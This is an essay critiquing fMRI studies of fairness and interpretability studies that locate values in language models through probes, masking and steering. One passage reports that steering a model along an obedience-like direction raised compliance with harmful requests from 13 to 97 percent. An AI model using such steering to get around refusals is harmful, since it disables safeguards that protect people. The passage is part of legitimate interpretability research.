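Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he was addressing "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics", though people sometimes cite the salmon as proof that fMRI doesn't work. Those researchers were a sizeable minority, since only 347 of 490 studies (71 percent) in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, just 9 of 42 had.

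The brain map in the 2003 ultimatum game study also shows voxels that passed P < 0.001, so by itself it would deserve some suspicion. But later experiments, including one that corrected for multiple comparisons across the whole brain, found the same response in the insula and anterior cingulate, and chance would be unlikely to produce that agreement. Multiple comparisons are a more serious worry for results that have appeared only once.

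### Choosing voxels and measuring them with the same data

Correcting for multiple comparisons helps establish whether an effect exists, but the estimate of its size can still be badly wrong. This happens in circular analysis, where researchers use the same data to choose voxels and to estimate the effect in them.

Suppose researchers scan 19 people and correlate the activity of each of 1,000 independent voxels with how often people reject unfair offers. Suppose none of the voxels is actually related to rejection. With so few people, about ten voxels will still have a correlation above 0.53, the threshold for P < 0.01 in a one-tailed test. If the researchers select those ten and report their average correlation, it will be about 0.59. In 19 new people, the same ten voxels would have an average correlation of about zero.

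Now suppose the true correlation is 0.3 in every voxel. About 130 voxels pass the threshold, so the researchers can tell that a real correlation exists. But the average correlation in those voxels is about 0.61, which is about twice the true value and almost the same as the average from pure noise.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, suspected this problem because many published correlations seemed too high to be possible. Measurement error weakens correlations:

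observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

A measure's reliability is how closely its results agree when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated that reliability is at most about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if brain activity and personality were perfectly related, the observed correlation should then be at most about 0.74. Many of the 274 significant correlations they collected from 55 papers were higher than that.

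Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated their correlations, and got answers for 53 of the papers. In 28, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the behaviour, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show that this method can produce strong correlations from noise, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. The strongest correlations averaged −0.87.

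Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, looked beyond correlations with personality. Of 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 described their methods too vaguely to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't think the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion may be small.

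In one of their demonstrations, they trained a classifier to tell from activity in the temporal lobe which of two tasks people were doing. It was right more than 90 percent of the time, but it did equally well on random numbers. Although they had trained and tested the classifier on separate scans, they had used all the scans, including the test scans, to choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels without the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer identify the task, but it could still identify the category of object people were looking at about 75 percent of the time.

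Their other demonstration is closer to the fairness studies. They simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They chose voxels that were more active in A than in D, then tested whether those voxels were more active in A than in B. A correct test at the 5 percent level should find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations. Their test found a difference in 20 of 100, because the selection favored voxels where noise happened to raise activity in A.

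Sanfey and colleagues may have made this mistake. They identified the insula by comparing unfair offers from people with fair offers from people. They then reported that it was also more active for unfair offers from people than for unfair offers from a computer, with P = 0.02 on the left and 0.03 on the right. In the main text, they don't mention using separate data for the second comparison. If they used the same voxels and trials for both, part of the difference between people and computers could be an artefact. That difference was important evidence that the insula responds to more than a small payment.

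Vul and colleagues list the correlation between insula activity and rejection among the independent ones, which don't have this problem. Their list of circular correlations includes one from a fairness study by Tania Singer and colleagues (2006), in which men showed a weaker empathic brain response to the pain of someone who had played unfairly. That correlation may be inflated, but the difference between the men's responses to fair and unfair players doesn't depend on it.

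### Replies from the criticised researchers

Matthew Lieberman, Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager defended the field in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They said researchers drew their conclusions from a single valid step, a search of the whole brain for correlations that differ from zero. In their view, the correlation values and scatterplots reported afterwards only described what the search had found. They accepted that these values are biased upwards, but used the survey's figures to estimate the bias at about 0.12, which they called modest.

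Singer, Mbemba Jabbi and other colleagues similarly argued that the key question is often whether and where a correlation exists, rather than how strong it is, according to Lindquist and Gelman's *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, objected that the criticism wrongly cast suspicion on sound methods for testing hypotheses.

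Vul and colleagues answered in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009) that researchers had in fact emphasized the size of their correlations. One paper had compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much variation, 74 percent against 16. They also rejected the estimate of 0.12, because the bias varies from study to study and only reanalyzing the original data can reveal it. In the one such reanalysis they knew of, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which reduced the share of variation explained from 66 to 31 percent.

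Critics of Vul and colleagues had a better point about sample size. Vul and colleagues had simulated only ten people when they produced correlations of about 0.8 from noise, while the studies in their survey had 18 on average. They replied that the studies with correlations that high averaged only 12 people.

The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman concluded that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation isn't zero, but that the reported size will be "radically inflated". This seems right, and the two sides disagreed less about statistics than about what the papers had claimed. A circular correlation can still be evidence that activity somewhere in a region is related to a behaviour, but it tells us very little about how well the activity predicts the behaviour, which is what readers want to know when told that a region explains why some people are fairer than others.

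A researcher can avoid the problem by using half of the scans to choose voxels and the other half to measure the effect. Vul and colleagues first recommended splitting each participant's scans, but conceded in their reply that a stricter test on different people might be necessary. Splitting each person's scans still leaves the result dependent on who happened to take part.

### How much can 19 people show?

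The correlation of −0.45 between insula activity and acceptance was not circular, but it came from only 19 people. To calculate how uncertain it is, we first convert r to a quantity z whose sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = −0.45, z is −0.485. With 19 people the standard error is 1/√16, or 0.25, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from −0.975 to 0.005. Converting back gives an interval for r from −0.75 to just above zero. Insula activity could therefore account for anywhere from none to more than half of the differences in how often people accept unfair offers.

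The acceptance rates were also imprecise. Sanfey and colleagues calculated each participant's rate from only four offers, the $8:$2 and $9:$1 splits that seemed to come from people, so each rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

Small samples also inflate the results that reach significance. With 19 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.39 in size to pass a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation were −0.2, a study this small could detect it only if it overestimated it about twofold. The correlation for the left insula was −0.39, about the smallest that could have passed.

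A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the power of neuroscience studies in *Power failure*. According to Replication Index's *Power Failure in Neuroscience* (2014), they calculated power for 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses, using each study's sample size and the pooled estimate of the effect. The median power was 21 percent.

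Low power also makes it less likely that a significant result is true. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, 20 of which are correct. With 21 percent power, they will get significant results for about four of the correct ones. At the 5 percent significance level, they will also get them for about four of the 80 false ones, so about half of their positive results will be wrong. With 80 percent power, they would get significant results for about 16 correct hypotheses and still only about four false ones.

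Detecting correlations between people's brains and their behaviour may take far larger samples than the fairness studies used. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) related brain structure and function to cognitive ability and mental health in three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 with 80 percent power takes about 300 people.

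Those results don't transfer directly to the ultimatum game. Insula activity during an offer may be more closely related to the response to that offer than resting brain measurements are to cognitive test scores. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, also argue that models combining many regions into one prediction need fewer participants. But the 2003 claim concerns a single region, and its correlation is almost three times the largest one that Marek and colleagues could replicate.

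Other results in the fairness literature have the same weakness. Baumgartner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between coupling and rejection in 32 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.67. In the punishment study, the comparison meant to show that caudate activity reflects anticipated satisfaction included 11 men. With 11 participants, a correlation must exceed 0.60 to be significant in a two-tailed test, so any significant correlation will look strong even if the true one is weak.

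### Comparing people with themselves

Small samples are much less of a problem when researchers measure the difference between a person's brain responses to unfair and fair offers than when they look for correlations across people, because each person is compared with themselves. People differ in their blood vessels, in how far they move in the scanner and in the overall strength of their signal. Many of these differences affect both responses about equally, so they cancel when researchers subtract one from the other. They remain in a correlation across people, where they can hide a real relation or create a false one.

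Suppose the insula's extra response to unfair offers averages 0.8 times its standard deviation across people. A two-tailed test in that region with 19 people would detect the response about 90 percent of the time. With the same 19 people, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.45 only about half the time. Marek and colleagues contrast the associations they studied with within-person effects and the effects of interventions, which tend to be larger.

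A comparison that reliably detects an effect within people may still measure differences between them poorly. If nearly everyone's insula responds to unfair offers by a similar amount, the average response will be easy to detect, but the small differences between people will be mostly noise. A robust average response to unfairness is therefore little evidence that people with a stronger response reject more offers.

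The 2003 study seems to provide within-person evidence on that question too, since the right insula was more active before rejections than before acceptances. But Sanfey and colleagues describe this as a comparison of individual trials across participants. If they pooled all the trials, people who rejected more offers contributed more of the rejected trials. If those people also had higher insula responses overall, that alone would produce the trial result, even if no one's insula responded differently to the offers they accepted and the ones they rejected. The two results may therefore not be independent evidence.

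### How large must a cluster be?

Many researchers correct for multiple comparisons using clusters. They apply a lenient threshold to each voxel, then keep only groups of neighbouring voxels that are larger than noise would usually produce. This requires knowing how large noise clusters get, which depends on how smooth the noise is.

Vul and colleagues found a simple mistake in several papers, including a well-known study of social rejection by Naomi Eisenberger, Lieberman and Kipling Williams. The researchers had required P < 0.005 and clusters of ten voxels, and believed this made false positives extremely rare. They had apparently relied on simulations of a single flat slice with little smoothing. In a simulation of the full three-dimensional scan, noise produced a cluster of that size almost every time, and the minimum should have been 41 voxels.

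In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson showed that standard software could also produce too many false positives. They took scans of people at rest, divided the people into random groups and analysed the data as if it came from an experiment. About 5 percent of these analyses should have found an effect by chance, but with some settings up to 70 percent did. The similarity between voxels falls off more slowly with distance in real scans than in the software's statistical model, so noise forms larger clusters than the model predicts. The error was worst with lenient thresholds for individual voxels. Testing each voxel separately, rather than in clusters, did not produce too many false positives.

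The paper originally said that its results cast doubt on about 40,000 fMRI studies, and newspapers repeated the number. A later correction removed the number. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the most problematic kind of setting. Even those papers aren't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would pass a stricter test.

The fairness results most at risk are those close to the threshold for significance. One is the insula cluster from the experiment where people rejected unfair offers on behalf of someone else. It only just reached the required size, and it would no longer be significant if the software had underestimated that size by even 2 percent. The difference in brain activity between unfair and fair offers doesn't depend on such a small margin, since it has appeared in many samples and with different methods of correction.

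### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even researchers who avoid these mistakes have to make many reasonable choices, such as how much to blur the images, how to correct for head movement and where to draw the boundaries of a region. To see how much these choices matter, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about brain activity, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

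Eighty-four percent of the teams reported a significant result for the hypothesis that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls as the possible loss grows. Only about 6 percent did for three hypotheses about the amygdala. Teams disagreed more on the other five hypotheses, for which between 21 and 37 percent reported a significant result. Two of these five concerned a higher response in the ventral striatum to possible gains. Tabibnia and colleagues found that this region, among others, was more active for fair offers.

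The teams had little reason to prefer a positive answer, but researchers with a paper to publish have one. If 30 percent of reasonable analyses give a significant result, someone who tries three has about a 66 percent chance of getting at least one significant result, assuming the results are independent. In practice the analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but still higher than for someone who commits to one analysis beforehand.

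The teams' brain maps were much more consistent than their conclusions. Before the teams applied a threshold, most of the maps showed similar patterns of stronger and weaker activity. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, cite a 2023 reanalysis that also found the results more consistent than people had first appreciated. Two teams with nearly the same value for a region can still disagree, because the team just above the threshold reports activity there and the team just below it reports none.

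Taylor and colleagues show how this can mislead readers of a single study. With a conventional threshold, their map of a task in which people must ignore distractions shows activity in one area, on the right side of the brain. When they add the weaker results in fainter colours, a similar response appears on the left, along with activity in many other places. A reader who saw only the first map would wrongly conclude that only the right side was involved. Taylor and colleagues recommend always showing the weaker results, which most major software packages now allow.

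Thresholding also affects claims about "the" fairness region. The voxels that pass a threshold are those with the strongest evidence, and others may respond almost as much. A map with a bright insula on a blank background therefore can't establish that only the insula responds.

The agreement between the maps eases concerns about differences in analysis, but not about noise in the data. All 70 teams used data from the same 108 people, so if those people were unusual in some way, the maps would all reflect it. Checking for this requires data from new participants.

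### Which results become prominent

Researchers also choose which results to emphasise. Bennett and colleagues report that some researchers corrected certain comparisons in a study and left others uncorrected, depending on how each turned out. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that circular analysis makes results look cleaner, and so more attractive to editors and reviewers. Vul and colleagues suspected that some papers in their survey got into leading journals partly because their correlations were so high. High correlations tended to come from small studies, so a preference for them would also favour less reliable results.

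Researchers who expect the insula to respond in fairness experiments may test it less strictly than other regions and name it in the paper's title. Readers may then pay less attention to other regions that responded.

### Which fairness findings hold up

The best-supported finding is still that people's anterior insula and anterior cingulate are more active, on average, when they receive an unfair offer than when they receive a fair one. None of the statistical faults convincingly explains this difference, although it may be smaller on average than the early studies suggested.

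The claim that insula activity predicts rejection is much weaker. It was originally based on a correlation that could be close to zero and a comparison between trials that may not be independent of it. Later studies have produced conflicting results about when insula activity and rejection are related. The evidence that caudate activity measures the satisfaction of punishing a cheat depends heavily on data from 11 men. The claim that fairness itself is rewarding is based partly on data from 12 students, and other ultimatum game studies have not found the same activity in the striatum.

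Some other findings seem never to have been directly replicated, with the same task and analysis on new people. These include the 14-second shift in the trustee's caudate signal over repeated rounds of the trust game, and the link between insula activity and equal shares in the orphanage experiment. Neither has an obvious statistical flaw, and the trust study was large for its time, but these strengths don't replace testing on a second sample.

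## Probes, attention heads and neurons linked to values

Some researchers look for values in language models much as neuroeconomists looked for fairness in the brain. They compare a model's activations on texts that show some value with its activations on texts that don't, and pick out the parts that differ most. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*. They looked for "value heads", attention heads linked to honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. The last three are closer to style than to values, which makes them a useful comparison.

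### A probe for every attention head

The researchers took labelled examples of each quality from existing datasets:

| Quality | Texts | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | True answers | False answers |
| Harmlessness | HH-RLHF, pairs of replies that people compared | The preferred reply | The other reply |
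| Helpfulness, coherence | HelpSteer2, replies rated from 0 to 4 | Rated 4 | Rated 0 or 1 |
| Complexity, verbosity | HelpSteer2 | Rated 3 or 4 | Rated 0 |

They gave the model each question together with its answer and recorded the activation x of every head at the last token. For each head, they then trained a linear probe:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here p is the estimated probability that the text is a positive example, and θ·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with the weights θ learned during training. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so probing every head takes 1,024 probes for each quality.

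Ma and colleagues ranked the attention heads by probe accuracy on test items not used for training. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 percent of heads had a probe accuracy above 0.8 for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence. They conclude that models depend on a few specialised components for these values.

The probes alone can't support that conclusion. They show where the label is easy to decode, and the number of heads that count as accurate depends on the cutoff. The model also wrote none of the texts, and a head that responds differently to true and false answers when the model reads them may not affect whether the model's own answers are true.

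### How much harm does masking any heads do?

To test whether the models use these heads, Ma and colleagues masked them by multiplying their output by a small factor such as 0.001. They masked the top 15 percent of heads for each quality, about 154 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and for comparison the same number of random heads. Another model, Qwen3-30B, then judged whether each new answer was honest, helpful and so on. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that passed. The last column is the drop from masking random heads divided by the drop from masking value heads.

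| Quality | Intact | Random heads masked | Value heads masked | Share of drop that random masking produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 43% |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 16% |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Harmlessness (MaliciousInstruct) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 77% |
| Harmlessness (JailbreakBench) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 38% |

Masking heads at random lowered this model's honesty score by 20 points, while masking its honesty heads lowered it by 47, so choosing honesty heads in particular accounts for about 27 points. Ma and colleagues write that masking up to 15 percent of the model's heads at random has "minimal impact", which is roughly right for helpfulness but not for honesty. The random set wasn't unusually harmful, since five random sets gave an average honesty score of 0.40. In the other five models, random masking accounts for 23 to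 56 percent of the drop in honesty.

A 27-point effect is still large, and masking the honesty heads did more damage than masking the average random set in all six models. The evidence on harmlessness is weaker, because the difference was not significant in two models. In one of them, Yi-1.5-9B, masking the harmlessness heads did slightly less damage than random masking on average. Yi-1.5-6B, whose harmlessness Ma and colleagues say "collapses" without its value heads, gave safe answers only 11 to 16 percent of the time to begin with.

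Even the statistically significant results should be interpreted with caution. The researchers compared the score after masking value heads with the average score after masking five random sets, which tests whether value heads matter more than the average random set. For harmlessness in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was significant (P = 0.014), but the score was only 1.5 standard deviations below the random average, so perhaps one random set in ten would lower the score as much.

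The random heads could also come from anywhere in the model, whereas the heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness are mostly in the middle layers. If masking heads in the middle layers is especially damaging, any set of heads from there would look important. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control.

A masked model may also score badly because it can no longer write properly. In one example, Qwen3-8B with its harmlessness heads masked starts to plan a lottery scam, then repeats the same sentence about sending the email. Ma and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 10.14 on Wikipedia text whether they masked value heads, random heads or none. Each of the other models they tested also had the same score in all three conditions, to two decimal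 places. Silencing 154 heads is unlikely to reduce honesty by 20 points or more and leave text prediction unchanged, so the masks may not have been active during this test.

Another result is odd if probe accuracy measures a head's importance. Masking the 10 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B with the most accurate helpfulness probes lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.71, but masking the top 15 percent lowered it to 0.34. The last 50 or so heads had less accurate probes than the first hundred, yet adding them to the mask lowered the score far more. Coherence shows the same pattern, though honesty doesn't. Perhaps the remaining heads can compensate until too many are missing, and the large drops then partly reflect how many heads the researchers removed.

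### Readable but unused

Probes predicted complexity accurately from many attention heads. Yet in five of the six models, masking the complexity heads did not reduce the complexity of answers significantly more than random masking did. Either the models don't use the information these heads carry, or enough other heads carry it too.

Ma and colleagues also steered the value heads towards their activations on the positive examples. Steering the complexity heads of Yi-1.5-9B raised its complexity score from 0.76 to 0.86, although masking them hadn't lowered it. Steering certain heads can therefore change a behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't depend on them. Steering the honesty heads raised honesty by only 3 to 7 points in the three larger models.

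Probes can find information that a network doesn't use. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts two results from 2021. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that networks can encode properties their task doesn't require. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing, which removes the information about a property from a network's activations and tests whether its behaviour changes. If the behaviour stays the same, the network apparently wasn't using the information, even though a probe could read it.

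Information the network doesn't use may remain because nothing removes it. Each layer adds to the running vector, so something an early layer computed can still be there at the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this "leftover" information. It also warns against concluding that information is absent when a probe fails, because the information can be present in a form too complex for the probe to read.

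*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more detailed test, which used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features. Some features mattered to both a probe and the model's output, while others mattered only to the probe. Ablating the shared features changed the output much more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses. Applying this test to honesty might show that some of the features that make a head's probe accurate have little effect on the model's answers.

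### Ranking and testing on the same items

Ma and colleagues ranked heads by their accuracy on the test items, then used the same test sets to measure the effect of masking heads for every quality except harmlessness. This resembles the circular analysis that inflated correlations in brain imaging, but the ranking depends on how well a probe classifies ready-made answers, while the masking test uses answers the model writes itself. There is no special reason to expect a head that ranks highly by luck to affect what the model writes, so luck in the ranking should mostly weaken the masking effect rather than exaggerate it.

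Sharing the questions could still cause some bias. Suppose some heads mainly process health topics and the test set happens to contain many health questions. The ranking might then favour those heads, and masking them would do more harm on this test set than on new questions.

The probe accuracies are more clearly inflated. A fifth of TruthfulQA is about 163 questions, so if each counts as one item, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/163), or about 0.03. Among 1,024 independent probes that were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would exceed its true accuracy by about 0.10 by chance. Real heads differ in quality and carry related information, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

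Ma and colleagues used separate data to rank and test heads only for harmlessness, ranking them on HH-RLHF and testing them on two other benchmarks. Value heads differed less consistently from random ones for harmlessness than for honesty or helpfulness. Ranking heads on the test items may have improved the results for honesty and helpfulness, or the harmlessness labels may have been less useful for finding relevant heads. They could have avoided this doubt by ranking the heads on part of the training data.

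How they labelled the examples made a bigger difference. Counting only replies rated 0 as incoherent, instead of those rated 0 or 1, gave a very different ranking of the heads (r = 0.24). Masking the coherence heads lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.22 with the original definition, but raised it to 0.85 with the alternative.

Ma and colleagues explain that the alternative labels give too few negative examples for a reliable ranking, and they take the larger drop as evidence for their original labels. They may be right, but researchers who choose labels because they produce a larger drop will tend to overestimate that drop, as imaging researchers overestimate effects when they choose among analyses by their results.

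### Do the labels measure the named value?

TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, but an honest person says what they believe and can be mistaken. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Yi-1.5-9B answers that both halves of a severed earthworm will likely survive. After the researchers steer its honesty heads, it answers that one half will eventually die. The second answer is more accurate, but nothing suggests that the first contradicted what the model had encoded as true. "Truth heads" would be a better name, though it still assumes that the probes detect truth rather than another feature common in true answers, such as cautious wording.

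The harmlessness labels have a different problem, in that they only record which of two replies to the same prompt people preferred. The researchers labelled the preferred reply harmless and the other harmful, but both may have been harmless, or both harmful. A probe could do well on such pairs by detecting refusals or politeness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) cites evidence that reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences from comparisons like these, rely on fairly shallow cues.

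*Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates the general problem with grammar. A probe that seems to distinguish nouns from verbs may only be identifying particular words, since most of them are nearly always one or the other. The same could happen with values whenever a label correlates with a simpler feature, as harmlessness might with politeness. Researchers can check by testing the probe on examples that have one without the other, such as polite replies that give dangerous instructions.

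The judge in the masking tests adds more uncertainty. The prompts that Ma and colleagues published give it only the answer, without the question, so it lacks the information to rate the honesty of a reply like "No, they don't", which depends on what "they" refers to. To check the judge, a person labelled 50 answers for harmlessness and 50 for honesty. Agreement between the judge's labels and the person's, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.88 for harmlessness but 0.62 for honesty. The judge's agreement with GPT-5 on honesty was only 0.44.

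### Heads shared by several values

Many honesty heads are not specific to honesty, because they are also harmlessness or helpfulness heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, each set has 154 heads, and any two sets share between 86 and 95 of them, or around 60 percent. About 23 would be shared by chance. The overlap is similar, at roughly half to two thirds, in the other models for which Ma and colleagues report it.

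Ma and colleagues acknowledge that masking the heads for any of these three values also affected the other two. They also argue mathematically that several values can be steered at once with little interference, but this argument assumes that the values share only a few heads, an assumption inconsistent with their own counts.

Some heads may carry a lot of information about the whole text, which would make their probes accurate for almost any property. Researchers can check this by training probes for something unrelated to values, such as whether the text mentions food. If the same heads rank highest, their high rank for honesty is only weak evidence that they have a specific role in honesty.

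An attention head shared by two values can still represent them in different directions. For each shared head, Ma and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions. An angle of 0° means the same direction, 180° the opposite one, and 90° no relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 64° for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 94° for harmlessness and honesty. They suggest that angles above 90° may reflect a fundamental tension between harmlessness and honesty. However, each head's activation has 128 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size are usually within about 10° of a right angle, so an average of 94° mostly indicates that the two directions are unrelated.

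The directions may therefore be more specific than the heads. But masking a head removes its entire output, so these experiments can't show whether a particular direction is specific to honesty.

### Neurons for two principles of fairness

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the altruism study, searched for neurons linked to two ideas of fairness. Formal equality means treating social groups identically, while difference awareness means recognising that a group's situation can justify different treatment. Some of their test questions ask whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or White Americans in a certain occupation. The benchmark counts equal treatment as correct for sewing machine operators, where representation is fairly balanced, but favours an effort for Black Americans among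 postsecondary teachers, because Black Americans are underrepresented there.

The researchers kept the question the same and inserted one of two labels into the conversation, as if the model had already decided which principle applied. The labels were "liberty" for formal equality and "difference" for difference awareness, after the philosopher John Rawls. For each neuron, they computed

Δa = a(correct label) − a(opposite label)

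where a is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt. In each layer, they selected the 100 neurons whose activation the correct label raised most. They then switched these neurons off and gave the model the same question again, with the correct label.

Across seven models, switching off the difference-awareness neurons reduced correct answers by 14.2 percentage points in scenarios that called for different treatment. Switching off the formal-equality neurons reduced them by 20.4 points in scenarios that called for equal treatment. Switching off equally many random neurons from the same layers reduced them by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively. The separation is much cleaner than in the value heads study, and the control avoids comparing middle layers with the whole model.

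The neurons clearly affect the model's answers, but they may not represent principles of fairness. The two conditions differ in the inserted word, so some of the selected neurons may only carry the word "difference" forward from the prompt. Switching them off would then stop the model from using an instruction. The researchers could test this by wording each principle in several ways, or by using arbitrary codes as labels, and keeping only the neurons that respond every time.

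The random neurons are also a weak control. A neuron that responds strongly to the label is probably quite active, whereas many random neurons will be nearly inactive, so switching them off changes little. Equally active neurons that don't respond to the label would be a stricter control. Zhang and colleagues also report the effect of each set of neurons only in scenarios where its own principle applies. We therefore don't know whether switching off the equality neurons has less effect in scenarios that call for different treatment, as it should if they are specific to equality.

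The researchers selected a new set of neurons for every scenario, so there is no fixed group of fairness neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, each set has 3,200 neurons. Across 2,000 scenarios, the sets for formal equality included 35,960 different neurons, and those for difference awareness included 44,503. Selecting neurons in half of the scenarios and switching them off in the other half would show whether any of them have an effect across scenarios.

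Zhang and colleagues argue that models use equal treatment as a mental shortcut. Part of their evidence is that, when they inserted no label, the equality neurons were more active in total than the difference-awareness neurons in most scenarios (1,963 of 2,000 in Llama 3.1 8B). But without a label, the same model chose equal treatment in at most 39 percent of the affirmative action scenarios. Inferring a tendency towards equality from these activations is a reverse inference, and in this case the model's answers are evidence against it.

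### Values a model expresses unasked

A model may give a generous answer because training made it generous or because a prompt told it to be. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the same internal mechanism produces both kinds of answer. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and tradition.

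The researchers collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and generated two replies to each. The model wrote one reply without special instructions. For the other, the researchers used a system prompt (background instructions) to make it prioritise a certain value. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as expressing the value or not. Within each condition, the researchers subtracted the average activation on replies that didn't express the value from the average on those that did. This gave an "intrinsic" vector and a "prompted" vector for every value.

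The two vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions. To find out what each contributed independently, Han and colleagues removed the part of one that lay along the other:

v_int⊥ = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt)/(v_prompt · v_prompt)] v_prompt

They did the same for the prompted vector and steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four. The table gives the average change in how strongly the model endorsed a value, across ten values and five languages:

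| Steering vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, intrinsic part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the part the two vectors share, the prompted vector kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect. In free-form answers, both lost about half. Han and colleagues used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of steering, so the gains measured on it may be somewhat too high. But steering also worked on separate tests, including dilemmas in which two values conflict.

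The shared part seems to reflect what the values mean. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. When reduced to two dimensions, the ten shared directions roughly reproduced this arrangement, but the differences between the vectors did not. Vectors from English texts also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they probably don't capture only particular English words.

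The part unique to the prompted vectors had less to do with values. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference while giving it harmful requests and a prompt that encouraged it to comply. The requests' success rate on one benchmark rose from 13.3 to 97.2 percent. Steering along the same direction made models more likely to follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation.

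This makes sense given how the researchers built the vectors. When a prompt asks for benevolence, the replies that express benevolence also follow the prompt, so the vector captures obedience along with benevolence. Anyone who looks for a value by telling a model to have it risks the same confusion. This risk applies to the altruism study, where the researchers also used persona prompts. The intrinsic vectors are closer to a value in the sense used here, because the model expresses the value without being told to.

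### Is there a stable value to locate?

Before looking for a value such as fairness inside a model, researchers need evidence that the model weighs fairness across many settings. Otherwise they may find a component that explains the model's answers to one prompt and mistake it for a value.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable giving is in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each version to eight models ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, which could be a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice.

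Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly deviated from this when the wording, amount or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and, to a lesser extent, Mixtral were much more erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are the same currency. Longer system prompts also affected the split. The system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including models from other companies.

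A model can hold a value even if its generosity varies with the amount or the resource being shared. People give away a smaller share when the amount is larger, and someone who cares about equality may reasonably treat water differently from money. But an abbreviation is not a reason to be more generous. If a component increases Gemini's giving only when the prompt mentions "BTC", calling it an altruism component would be misleading.

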